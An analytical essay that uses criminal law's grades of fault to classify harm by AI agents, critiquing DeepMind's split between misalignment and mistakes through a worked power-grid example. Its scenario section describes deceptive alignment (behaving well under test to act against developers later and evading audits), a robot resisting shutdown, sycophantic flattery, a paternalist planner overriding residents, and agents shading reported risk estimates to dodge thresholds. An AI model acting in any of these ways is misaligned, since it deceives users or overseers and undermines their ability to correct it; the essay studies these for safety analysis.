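# Using criminal law's grades of fault to classify harm done by AI systems

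## The four grades of fault and the line between misalignment and mistake

Criminal law in most common-law countries requires both a guilty act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*) before a court convicts. A man who shoves a stranger down a flight of stairs has committed a crime, but a man who has a seizure and knocks the stranger down the same stairs has not, even if the injuries are identical. The law also grades these states of mind by seriousness, so someone who meant to kill faces a heavier charge than someone who killed through gross carelessness.

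AI developers have begun to sort harm in a related way. An AI agent, a model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps by itself, can do damage that nobody asked it to do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, divides such harm into misalignment and mistakes, according to whether the system knew what it was doing. Criminal law covers the same range with four grades of fault, and has a large body of doctrine on the hard cases between them. Whether the four grades would sort AI harm better than the two categories depends a good deal on the exact wording of both.

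### The four grades

The grades come from the *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal statute that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors, completed in 1962 for state legislatures to copy. Older statutes described fault with words such as malice and wickedness. According to the teaching notes in Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, the drafters wanted legislatures to replace such words, which have no fixed meaning, with four defined terms ranked from most to least culpable. Many legislatures adopted similar provisions. In *Stated Culpability Requirements*, the legal scholar England (2022) regards the culpability provisions as the model statute's most significant influence on American criminal law, and reviews case law from twenty-five states whose own provisions show that influence.

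Section 2.02(2) of the *Model Penal Code* defines four grades of fault for causing a harmful result, such as a death or a fire. A person causes the result *purposely* when causing it is his "conscious object". He causes it *knowingly* when he is aware that his conduct is "practically certain" to bring it about, whether or not he wants it. He causes it *recklessly* when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of it, and *negligently* when he should have been aware of such a risk and was not.

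Recklessness and negligence also require that ignoring the risk, or failing to notice it, be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved, given the purpose of the conduct and the facts the person knew. An ordinary lapse of attention is therefore not enough for criminal negligence, even if it would lose a civil suit. The risk must also be unjustifiable as well as substantial, so a surgeon who knows that one patient in ten dies during an operation is not reckless in performing it on a patient who would certainly die without it. The two grades differ in whether the person was aware of the risk. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend is reckless if they thought about oncoming traffic and pulled out anyway, and negligent if it never occurred to them.

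Strict liability ranks below negligence and makes a person liable for a harm whatever their state of mind. The model statute allows it for violations, which are minor offences, and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose it. New Hampshire enacted much the same rule. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* requires one of the four states of mind for a person to be guilty of any murder, felony or misdemeanor, but not of a violation.

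Proof of a higher grade also satisfies a lower one, under section 2.02(5). A prosecutor who must show recklessness can do it by showing knowledge or purpose, and proof that a defendant lit a fire deliberately is no defense to a charge of starting it negligently. An assassin who fires from a mile away and expects to miss is far from practically certain that he will kill, yet he meets a requirement of knowledge because he acts with purpose. The grades therefore do not form a single scale of probability, since purpose depends on what the person was trying to do, while the three lower grades depend on what he believed or ought to have noticed.

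When a statute names no state of mind, section 2.02(3) of the *Model Penal Code* requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness for guilt, so negligence is not enough.

A grade of fault also applies to one element of an offence at a time, where the elements are the person's conduct, the circumstances around it and its result. *§ 12.04 Model Penal Code*, a chapter of a criminal-law treatise, calls this a "straightforward elemental approach" and notes that it dispenses with the older contrast between general and specific intent. Suppose a man burns down his warehouse for the insurance money and a homeless person asleep inside dies. He set the fire purposely. If he had seen blankets by the door that week and ignored the risk that someone was sleeping there, he was reckless about both the person's presence, which is a circumstance, and the death, which is a result. A claim that he acted knowingly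 would therefore be incomplete unless it specified the element.

The definitions vary slightly by element. Knowledge of a circumstance means awareness that it exists. A result is still in the future when the person acts, so knowledge of a result means practical certainty that it will happen. When the seriousness of an offence depends on the person's state of mind, section 2.02(10) sets it by the lowest grade of fault that the evidence supports on any element. A person who deliberately strikes a match and recklessly causes a death has therefore committed a reckless killing, not a purposeful one.

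### The system and the people behind it

The grades of fault can be applied to an AI system's conduct or to that of its developers and deployers, and discussions of AI incidents often confuse the two. Grading the system's conduct means asking what it aimed at, how likely it judged the harm to be, and what it could have found out. For developers and deployers, the question is whether they knew, or should have known, that the system would behave as it did.

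An operator and an agent can differ in fault for the same harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing AI agents back to their owners, sorts harm by whether the human operator's intent was benign or malicious. One of its benign-operator examples is a customer-retention agent instructed to reduce cancellations. The agent discovers that guilt-laden follow-up messages work, and escalates until it is harassing people. The operator did not seek this, but the classification doesn't settle how to grade the agent's conduct. The agent may have picked up a pattern in the cancellation figures with no representation of anybody's distress, or it may have reasoned that the customers were upset and that upset customers stay. The agent's conduct would be graded differently in each case, though the operator is innocent in both. Conversely, a deployer who gives an agent control of a chemical plant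 without the sensor readings it needs may be reckless while the agent is not at fault.

Existing law covers only the question about people. The *Model Penal Code* defines a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association, so a company that builds a model can be a defendant but the model cannot. When applied to an AI system, a grade of fault describes how serious a fault its conduct shows, without implying that the system could deserve punishment. Borrowing the grades from criminal law is still worth trying because the question about the system's own conduct is less settled, and DeepMind tries to answer that question by distinguishing misalignment from mistakes.

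### What counts as knowing

The DeepMind paper concerns severe harm from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues name four areas of risk. Misuse is harm that a user deliberately instructs the system to cause, so it depends on a person's state of mind. Structural risks arise when many people, organisations and systems interact and no single one is at fault. The other two areas concern the system's own conduct. In misalignment, the system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". In a mistake, it produces a fairly short run of outputs that cause harm, without knowing that they would lead to harm the developer did not want. In the paper's example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line is due for maintenance, overloads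 it and causes an outage.

The line between misalignment and mistake depends almost entirely on the word "know", which the paper uses very expansively, as a footnote acknowledges. Its working definition replaces the word with a test of the reasons for a harmful output. The factor that explains the output is an *intrinsic reason* if the system could in principle predict it, which implies that the factor is present in the system or in its training. If the explanation is intrinsic and the designers would not endorse it, the behaviour is misaligned. The system need not be able to put the factor into words. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off the model's internal activations, to detect it. The paper compares such factors to unconscious biases, which affect what people do without their being able to report them.

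An *extrinsic reason* lies in the outside world. For example, an AI system makes a mistake when it tells a joke about death that would normally be funny, but nobody has told it that the user is at a funeral. It also makes a mistake when it designs a new chemical compound that turns out to have destructive properties the system did not know about.

This sense of knowledge is unusual compared with the legal definitions. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who acts knowingly is aware of something, and someone with an unconscious bias is unaware of it. Yet Shah and colleagues count an AI system with the equivalent of such a bias as knowing. They also count a model that training has led to "honestly believe" that some harmful action is good. A test of what the system could in principle have predicted is closer to the law's "should be aware", which defines negligence, than to its "aware". So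 although "knowingly" suggests the second-highest grade of fault, the test may also cover conduct that the law would grade considerably lower.

The definition also combines two elements. To know that it is causing harm the developer did not intend, the system has to know that harm will follow (a result) and that the developer does not want it (a circumstance). An agent might be certain of an outage and wrongly believe that the grid's operator had accepted one. Element-by-element grading would record knowledge of the outage and a lower grade for the operator's wishes. DeepMind's definition covers both elements with a single word, so it cannot record the difference.

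It would be unfair to treat these gaps as refutations, because Shah and colleagues state that their areas are "not a categorization" and are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. They give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious human to help it steal its own weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. They grouped the paths to harm by the remedies that suit them, and some overlap matters little for that purpose. Classifying actual incidents requires firmer boundaries, because each incident has to be assigned to a category.

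DeepMind has not revised the scheme in the documents it has published since, though its wording varied from the start. The April 2025 announcement of the paper listed the third area as "accidents" (Google DeepMind, 2025). In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still called the paper the best place to read their team's "overarching vision". They also described how the team still investigates whether malign intent caused suspicious model behaviour. In one case, apparent self-preservation turned out to come from ambiguous instructions.

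Company policy depends less on what a system knew. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets out the conditions under which Google will release or internally deploy its most capable models. It treats misalignment and the automation of AI research as a joint risk area, defined by what models can do and by their "misaligned propensities". The definition includes no test of knowledge, although a footnote cites the 2025 paper for safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise defines misalignment as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. It applies the word to an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user, because nobody intended such outputs. By that definition, the power-grid agent would also be misaligned if it habitually overloaded lines, whatever it knew. Because a propensity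 describes behavior over many occasions and a grade of fault judges a single act, the two usages can both be sound and still classify a given outage differently.

### Five agents and one transmission line

Adding numbers makes DeepMind's power-grid agent a sharper test. Suppose that rerouting power through a certain line gains 5 units, an outage loses 1,000, and checking the line's maintenance records first loses 0.5. Five agents each reroute the power, and each time the line burns out and causes an outage. The agents differ only in what they wanted, believed and did beforehand.

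Agent A wants the outage. Agent B wants only the 5 units, but is 99% sure that the outage will follow. Agent C also wants only the 5 units, and puts the chance of an outage at 20%. Agent D puts it at 0.1% and skips the check, which would have shown the fault. Agent E runs the check, finds nothing, and still puts the chance at 0.1%, since records can be wrong. The example stipulates these states, but investigators of a real incident would have to infer them, for instance from the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts.

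| Agent | Aim | Credence in an outage | Maintenance records | Expected loss | Legal grade, on a first reading | DeepMind's division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the outage | any | – | – | purpose | misalignment |
| B | the gain of 5 | 99% | – | 990 | knowledge | misalignment |
| C | the gain of 5 | 20% | – | 200 | recklessness | unclear |
| D | the gain of 5 | 0.1% | skipped; would have shown the fault | 1 | negligence | mistake |
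| E | the gain of 5 | 0.1% | checked; showed nothing | 1 | none | mistake |

Rerouting is worthwhile when the expected loss, which is the credence multiplied by 1,000, is less than the gain of 5, so the credence must be below 0.5%. C's credence is forty times that. D's is well below it, so rerouting was reasonable given what D believed. D's fault lies a step earlier, in saving 0.5 by declining to remove an expected loss of about 1. One could argue over whether so small a lapse is a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, or whether 99% is practical certainty, but the order of the five is harder to dispute.

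DeepMind's division puts A and B together, so it doesn't distinguish wanting a blackout from merely accepting one. B knew, in any ordinary sense, that it would cause the outage. A may not have known, if its sabotage was a long shot, but its own goal explains the outage. That goal is inside the system and no designer would endorse it, so A meets the intrinsic-reason test.

D and E both count as mistakes. Neither knew that the line would fail, and the cause was a defect in the line. D's habit of skipping easy checks could arguably be an intrinsic reason, perhaps left over from training that rewarded speed, but Shah and colleagues classify their own power-grid agent's failure as a mistake without asking whether it could have looked the line up, and D closely matches that agent. The division therefore gives the same label to an agent that could have prevented the outage for half a unit and to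 one that took the available precaution and was unlucky.

C is the hard case. By the plain wording, C made a mistake, because it did not know that an outage would follow. By the test of reasons, C looks misaligned, because the system contained the 20% estimate, where a probe might have found it, and was ready to risk 1,000 units to gain 5. Both readings are defensible, since the definitions treat knowledge as all or nothing and C is in between. The *Model Penal Code* has a grade that fits C, recklessness, and its default rule puts C on the guilty side of the line. The choice of reading matters more for an agent that acts often. If C's estimate is accurate, ten such gambles earn 50 units and cause two outages on average, and the plain wording counts each outage as a mistake.

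## Purpose and knowledge

Agent A wants the blackout and agent B merely accepts it, and English lawyers have separate names for these two states of mind. A person has *direct intent* when causing the harm is his aim or a step that his aim requires, and *oblique intent* when the harm is not his aim but he foresees it as a virtually certain result of what he does. These correspond roughly to purpose and knowledge in the *Model Penal Code*.

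The standard example comes from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. A man puts a bomb on his own aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not aim to kill the passengers, but he knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. One test for telling the two kinds of intent apart is whether the agent would consider its plan a failure if the harm did not occur. If the plane blew up and every passenger parachuted to safety, the owner would still collect his money, but a terrorist who had planted the same bomb to kill the passengers would have failed. In the power-grid example, if the line holds, A has failed and will presumably look for another line to overload, while B has its 5 units and carries on.

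The same question applies to means as well as ends. The owner may not enjoy the explosion, but he needs it to get the payout, so he intends it directly. An English court reached a similar result in 1960 in the case of a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption. Whatever his further motive, he intended to corrupt a public official, because the exposure depended on the bribe.

Oblique intent can support a murder conviction in England, within limits that the House of Lords set in *R v Woollin*. Woollin had thrown his baby son onto a hard surface in a temper, and the child died. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intention if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The Lords replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter because awareness of a substantial risk amounts only to recklessness. Under the current direction, a jury may not find intention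 on this basis unless it is sure that death or serious bodily harm was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant himself, not just a sensible observer, would have recognised this and did so.

The rule is harder to apply to a plan that is unlikely to succeed. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) supposes that the bomb on the aircraft has only a 1.5% chance of going off. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the owner is at most reckless about the deaths, because he is not practically certain that his conduct will kill anyone. The Law Commission has proposed wording that assesses the side effect on the assumption that the plan succeeds. Under that wording the owner intends the deaths, because they would then follow in the ordinary course of events. Suppose a version of agent B estimated a 10% chance that its rerouting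 would work, and was sure that the line would burn out if it did. It would be reckless about the outage under the Code and would intend it under the Law Commission's wording.

### Definitions written for algorithms

Courts infer intent from what people say and do, and from a shared sense of how people think. Several computer scientists have tried to restate the concept so that an investigator could test a program for it. Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) stays closest to the law. It covers algorithms that learn their own behaviour, such as trading programs, which may do things their owners never had in mind. Ashton expects such systems to cause harm more often as a side effect than as an aim. If that is right, agents like B will be more common than agents like A.

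On this account, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, believes that its action could bring the result about, and aims at the result. The first condition excludes the man who has a seizure at the top of the stairs. The fourth is awkward, because "aims at" is hardly clearer than "intends". Ashton therefore replaces it with a counterfactual test, under which the agent aimed at the result if it would have chosen a different action had this one been unable to produce it.

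An agent obliquely intends a harm when it directly intends something and believes the harm is an almost certain side effect of either its action or the intended result. The harm must also not be the opposite of what the agent intended. Because of this last condition, a father who throws his child from a burning house to save the child from something worse does not obliquely intend the injury, even though he knows the fall will cause it. Nor does a robot surgeon obliquely intend the death of a patient who will probably die in surgery but would certainly die without it.

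An agent has ulterior intent when it foresees a situation in which it would intend the harm and is already committed to acting that way if the situation arises. One of Ashton's examples shows how the three kinds of intent differ. A video recommender learns that it can keep people watching longer by showing them extreme material. If the users' distress is what keeps them watching, the recommender intends the distress as a means. If the distress is an almost certain by-product, the recommender intends it obliquely. If the recommender will show the material only to users who click on a particular kind of video, it has ulterior intent before anyone clicks.

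Blame and intention come apart in the work of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They describe an agent by the probabilities it gives to the effects of its actions and by a utility function, which assigns a number to how much it values each way things could turn out. The degree to which an agent is to blame for an outcome, having done *a* when it could have done *a′*, is

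> δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

where δ is how much more probable *a* made the outcome than *a′* would have done, or zero if *a* made it no more probable. The cost of each action is c, and N is a number, larger than any of the costs, that the modeller chooses. The larger N is, the less an expensive alternative excuses the agent. The overall degree of blame is the highest value across all the alternatives. Someone who lets a stranger die because a rescue would have cost his own life may have a δ of 1, but with a low N his blame is close to zero.

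If leaving the power where it was would have carried no risk or other disadvantage, agents B, C and D have degrees of blame of 0.99, 0.2 and 0.001. This scale has no threshold between recklessness and knowledge. It also ignores aims, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge. If A thinks its sabotage has a 1% chance of working, its degree of blame is 0.01, a twentieth of C's, although a criminal lawyer would rank A as the most blameworthy. The probability also doesn't have to be the agent's own. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, a lazy doctor who never read the warnings about a drug should be judged by the probability he would have assigned if he had read them. By that standard, D's degree of blame would be much higher, because the maintenance records would have shown the fault.

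Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent intends to affect an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good had that outcome been certain to turn out the way the agent's action would have left it. Testing one outcome at a time causes a problem when the agent has two sufficient reasons to act. Suppose Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella, and he gains 50 units of utility from each death. He would still have planted the bomb to kill Sibella if Rufus had been certain to die anyway, and vice versa, so he seems to have intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by testing sets of outcomes and keeping the smallest set that passes, which here contains both deaths.

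The result also depends on how the modeller divides up events. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model treats the collision and the man's death as separate events, whoever diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If the model treats them as one event, that person intends the death. An investigator who models an AI agent's options would face the same choice, and the way they draw the diagram might determine the grade of fault.

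### Running agents A and B through a definition

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep the method of holding outcomes fixed but correct a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which requires an intended outcome to be the best one that the agent thinks possible. Consider a recommender that maximises viewing time, and a user who sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The best possible outcome for the recommender is that the user falls asleep, though it cannot cause this. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the only viewing it intends is the viewing that happens when he falls asleep. By Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends the viewing that its choices cause and not the viewing that would happen anyway.

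Their definition concerns an agent that follows a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in a given situation if three conditions hold:

1. The outcome belongs to some set of outcomes Y, and the situation belongs to the set of situations W in which Y is held fixed.
2. For some alternative policy π′ that the agent could have followed, EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed in W as π would have left it), where EU is the utility that the agent expects.
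3. No smaller Y or W satisfies the second condition.

Less formally, the agent acted to get Y if it would have had no reason to act had Y been guaranteed. For example, someone who waters her plants to make them grow would stop if they were certain to grow anyway.

Suppose that agent A values an outage at 100 units and cares about nothing else, and that an outage can happen only if A reroutes the power. If A thinks rerouting would cause an outage with probability *p*, it expects 100*p* from rerouting and 0 from leaving the power alone. If we fix whether an outage occurs to match what would have happened under rerouting, leaving the power alone also yields an expected 100*p*, so the second condition holds. If we fix nothing, leaving the power alone yields 0 and the condition fails, so no smaller set satisfies it. A therefore intends the outage, whether *p* is 99% or 1%.

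Agent B values the gain at 5 units and the outage at 0, and it gets the gain whether or not the line burns out, so it expects 5 from rerouting. If we fix the outage, leaving the power alone yields 0, which is less than 5, so the condition fails. If we fix the gain instead, leaving the power alone yields 5 and the condition holds. Fixing both also satisfies the condition, but the third condition rules out that set because it contains a smaller one that passes. B therefore intends the gain but not the outage, even though it is 99% sure that the outage will happen.

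The result would be the same if B counted the outage as a small loss of 3 units. It would still expect a net gain of about 2 from rerouting and would go ahead. If it gave the outage its full weight of 1,000, it would expect a net loss of 985 and would never reroute. B is dangerous because it gives the outage so little weight, which a test of intention does not measure.

Ashton adds the missing category, oblique intent. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if its probability for that effect exceeds some threshold, either given the action or given that the intended result occurs. Where the threshold should lie is a separate question. B assigns the outage a probability of 99% in both cases, so it obliquely intends the outage at any threshold below 99%. Neither calculation uses B's utilities, so oblique intent is easier to establish than direct intent when nobody knows what a system is trying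 to achieve.

In practice nobody can read a utility function off a language model, so Ward and colleagues give a behavioural version, in which experimenters change the environment to guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent then behaves differently. They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of each level. An agent trained on those levels still ran to the end when the experimenters put the coin directly in front of it. Getting the coin was therefore not its reason for running to the end, although this could not have been detected from its training scores.

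They also tried the method on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, the model urged him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin, which is evidence that it had intended to get him to seek help. In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user mentioned that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the new wording changed how it balanced helpfulness and harmlessness. The teaching would be unintentional under the first explanation, but might not be under the second.

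### DeepMind's scenarios on the legal scale

Shah and colleagues illustrate misalignment and mistakes with scenarios, six of which can be given a legal grade. The grades below are provisional because each depends on what the system represented when it acted.

| Scenario | DeepMind's label | Legal grade | What could change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive alignment | misalignment | purpose, for the deception | the system has no aim that the deception serves |
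| Paternalist city planner | misalignment | knowledge, for what residents lose | it did not foresee the losses |
| Sycophancy | misalignment | anything from recklessness to no fault | whether it registers that its praise is false |
| Biased loan decisions | misalignment | negligence or no fault | it noticed signs of bias and went on |
| Glue on pizza | mistake | negligence or no fault | how easily it could have caught the error |
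| Joke at a funeral | mistake | no fault | the user had mentioned the funeral |

A deceptively aligned system behaves well in training and testing because it expects to pursue other aims later, when nobody can correct it. Misleading its developers is a means to those aims, so the system directly intends it. Ward and colleagues similarly argue that a coffee-fetching robot intends to resist being switched off, because it cannot fetch the coffee otherwise. The harm from the system's later actions has not yet happened, and Ashton's ulterior intent fits most closely here, since the system foresees a situation in which it would act against its developers and is committed to doing so. It would cause that harm purposely if it wants the harm, and only knowingly if it wants something else that brings the harm about.

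The paternalist planner overrides what residents want for what it believes is their own good. If it foresees that they will lose a neighbourhood they are fond of, for example, it knows that result in the legal sense, even though it believes they will be better off. It may also know that residents and developers would object. This case and deceptive alignment are the two in which "knowingly" has close to its ordinary meaning.

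Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they would like to hear, is harder to classify. A sycophantic model would have no reason to flatter if honest answers won the same approval, so it intends the approval and not the damage that flattery does. Suppose a user asks about a business plan. A model that works out that the plan will fail but praises it anyway knows that its praise is false, and is arguably reckless about the user's savings. A model that training has only made more agreeable, and that never assesses the plan, has not disregarded any risk, because it was aware of none. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) avoids this difficulty by defining misalignment as outputs that systematically steer decisions towards outcomes that developers and users do not intend. It gives sycophancy as an example, and mentions vulnerable users who receive unwarranted support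 for dangerous beliefs. Both versions of the model are misaligned by that definition, regardless of what either of them knew.

The loan model departs furthest from the legal meaning of knowledge. Suppose it has learned to mark down applicants from one ethnic group but never refers to the group in its stated reasoning. Researchers might train a probe that reads the applicant's group from the model's activations, which would show that the information is present. They might then alter those activations and find that the decisions change, which would show that the information has an effect. Neither result would show that the system was aware of refusing anyone because of their ethnicity. Without that awareness, it did not act with purpose, knowledge or recklessness. It was negligent if it had clear signs of the pattern and a reasonable agent would have noticed them, and otherwise it was not at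 fault. DeepMind's test of intrinsic reasons nevertheless classifies this as misalignment.

Advice to put glue on a pizza could well deserve a higher grade of fault than the loan decisions. A model that mistakes a joke on a web page for a recipe is unaware of any danger, so it is at most negligent. But if it would answer correctly when asked whether glue is food, it had everything it needed to catch the error, whereas the loan model may have had no way to detect its own bias. On the legal scale, an example that DeepMind classes as a mistake may therefore rank above one it classes as misalignment. The funeral joke ranks below both because nobody had given the system the fact it needed.

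### The case for and against so broad a "knowingly"

A developer has good reasons to keep the broad notion. If the cause of a harmful output lies in the model or its training, whether it is a prejudice or a plot, then examining them could in principle reveal it, and changing the training could remove it. If the cause lies outside, as with the funeral, examining the model would not have helped, and the developer needs to give the model better information or limit what it can do. A narrower test that required the model to state its reason would clear any system that had never learned to describe its reasons or had been trained to leave them out.

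But the broad notion groups learned bias with deliberate deception, though the two require different methods of detection. An auditor can find bias in a loan model by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's ethnic group. This works because the model treats test applications the same way as real ones. A deceptively aligned system that recognises the test will pass it. So the distinction between knowing and not knowing matters even to someone who only wants to choose a remedy and has no interest in blame.

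This is awkward for a scheme that groups risks by remedy. Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse from misalignment by "which actor has bad intent", because defending against bad human actors is very different from defending against bad AI actors. A loan model with an unnoticed bias has no bad intent under any of the definitions above. It would not have failed in its aim if it approved the two groups at the same rate, and it does not foresee treating them unequally.

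The objection is stronger against the word "knowingly" than against the test of intrinsic reasons, which is still a sensible guide to where a developer should look. A developer could keep the test, drop the word, and record separately whether the system aimed at the harm, foresaw it or was unaware of it. From that record, the developer could see that paired applications are a fair test of the loan model but should not be relied on for a deceptively aligned system.

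## How probable a harm must be before the agent counts as knowing

Agent B put the chance of an outage at 99% and agent C put it at 20%. On a first reading, B acted knowingly and C recklessly, but the threshold for knowledge has to be set somewhere between those figures.

### Thresholds without numbers

The *Model Penal Code* requires less certainty about existing facts than about results. A person knowingly causes a result only if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. To know that a fact exists, he need only be aware of a "high probability" of it, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist" (section 2.02(7)). This lower test covers a courier who strongly suspects that his suitcase holds drugs and avoids looking inside. The Code gives no figure for either test, or for the "substantial" risk that recklessness requires.

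States that copied the scheme also left out figures. The *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2022) define knowledge as awareness that a result is practically certain or that a circumstance is highly probable. For results, Montana requires only awareness of a high probability. An agent that put the chance of an outage at 90% might therefore count as knowing in Montana but only reckless in New Jersey.

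Because knowing a result requires a higher probability than knowing a fact, an agent can know a fact and still be only reckless about the result. Suppose the power-grid agent puts a heavy load on a line that it thinks is 90% likely to be overdue for repair, and it thinks an overdue line has a 90% chance of burning out under such a load. On most readings, it knows that the line is overdue. But it gives an outage from that cause a probability of only 81%, which is short of practical certainty, so it is reckless about the outage.

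In *People v. Hall* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court had to decide how likely a death must be for the risk to count as "substantial". A ski-lift operator had skied down a slope at Vail after work, fast and out of control, and killed another skier. The lower courts stopped the manslaughter case because they thought a risk was substantial only if the harm was more likely than not. The Supreme Court sent the case to trial, reasoning that a risk well below 50% can be substantial if the harm is grave enough. It gave the example of someone who loads one chamber of a revolver, points it at another person's head and pulls the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of death. C's 20% is slightly higher, though the court offered one in six as an illustration and named no minimum.

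That case also shows why a single probability threshold for recklessness would work badly. A one-in-six chance of killing someone is intolerable, but a one-in-six chance of scratching a parked car may not be worth prosecuting. Defendants also rarely have a number in mind when they act, so a jury would have to invent one, and people who knew the threshold could plan to stay just under it. In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), the legal scholar Laurence Tribe raised a related worry about using explicit probabilities to prove guilt. He thought jurors would give too much weight to whatever was easy to count and too little to everything else.

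A verbal standard makes it hard to treat like cases alike. One juror may take "practically certain" to mean 90% and another 99.9%, so the verdict on a defendant in between may depend on who sits on the jury. This argument is stronger for AI systems, because a developer may have several reviewers classifying thousands of incidents, and some agents produce numerical estimates before they act. The objection that the threshold should vary with the stakes is weaker for knowledge than for recklessness, because knowledge is defined without regard to how bad the harm is. A developer could sensibly fix a figure for knowledge, say 95%, and let the threshold for recklessness vary with the stakes. It would then have to avoid penalizing the agent in training for high estimates, or the agent might learn to report figures just below the threshold.

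A figure for the risk means little without the information it is based on. Given the information agent D had after skipping the records, the chance of an outage was 0.1%. For the clerk who kept the records, it was far higher. For someone who knew every fact, it was already close to one or zero, because the transmission line either had a fatal defect or did not. Johnson (2011), in *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing*, notes that theorists disagree about whether the objective probability of harm can settle whether conduct was lawful. He sides with the courts, which leave that question to the jury. The *Model Penal Code* at least judges how badly a person fell short by the facts he knew.

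### The builder who is sure that someone will die

With enough information, a person can also be sure that a harm will occur without being sure of any particular instance of it. Suppose a contractor plans a skyscraper that will take two thousand workers four years to build. From the industry's accident records, he is practically certain that at least one worker will die, however careful he is. He goes ahead, and a worker falls to his death. The contractor was aware that his conduct was practically certain to cause a death, as the definition of knowledge requires, but no prosecutor would charge him with murder.

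The legal scholar Kenneth Simons (2012), in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed*, distinguishes this *statistical knowledge* from the individualised knowledge of someone like the man who blows up his own aircraft. Simons thinks the law is broadly right to treat the contractor as much less culpable. He argues that an agent is not as much at fault as someone who knowingly causes harm merely because he takes many small risks, each tolerable alone, that add up. Other explanations are possible, and they lead to different answers about AI.

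The simplest explanation is that the skyscraper is worth building. Cities need buildings, the contractor has taken precautions, and every large project carries some risk of death. This explains why he is guilty of nothing, but it does not explain the case of a second contractor who leaves out the safety harnesses to save money and is sure that several men will die as a result. His conduct is plainly unjustified, but a court would be far more likely to convict him of manslaughter than of murder.

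Not knowing who will fall does not set the contractor apart from a man who leaves a bomb in a crowded station to destroy a locker full of documents, since the bomber cannot name his victims either. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which summarises the civil law of injuries, counts an agent as knowing that harm will occur only if it will befall a particular victim or someone in "a small class of potential victims within a localized area". People in a station are such a class, but a car company's customers are not. The limit is sensible for civil suits against manufacturers, but it is hard to see why blame should depend on it. Suppose a man hides a lethal capsule from the police by dropping it into one of a million medicine bottles on their way to the shops. His victim could be anyone in the country, but few people would think this made him much better than the bomber.

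One act is enough in the capsule and bomb cases, whereas the contractor's men lift thousands of beams, and each lift adds a tiny risk. This explanation depends on how one counts acts. The *Model Penal Code* leaves that open, since "conduct" can mean a single action or, "where relevant", a series of them. One could also say the contractor performed a single fatal act when he signed the contract. And some series plainly ought to count together. If a man fires across a busy road 500 times for amusement, and each shot has a 1% chance of killing a driver, the chance that he kills somebody is over 99%. It would be odd to accept the defence that he was never more than 1% sure a given shot would kill.

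The gunman differs from the careful contractor because none of his shots was acceptable on its own. So one might add up the risks in a course of conduct only if each was already unjustified. The contractor without harnesses is a difficult case because this rule would rank him with the gunman. Either courts are too lenient with employers, or the workers' decision to take a dangerous job for pay lowers his fault. I lean towards thinking that both are true, but the second point has little force for most harm done by AI agents, because the people harmed, such as those who lose power in a blackout, have not agreed to the risk.

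### Ten thousand small risks

AI agents make the contractor's position common, because a developer can run the same model many thousands of times. If each action has an independent probability *p* of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, that chance rises quickly as *n* grows.

| Actions | Expected number of harms | Chance of at least one |
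|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

Suppose that each action is a decision to reroute power, which gains 5 units but loses 1,000 if it causes an outage. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage passes 99% at 46,050 actions. A single run of the model, meaning one session on one task, faces an expected loss of 0.1 for a gain of 5. It doesn't know that it will cause an outage, and it isn't reckless.

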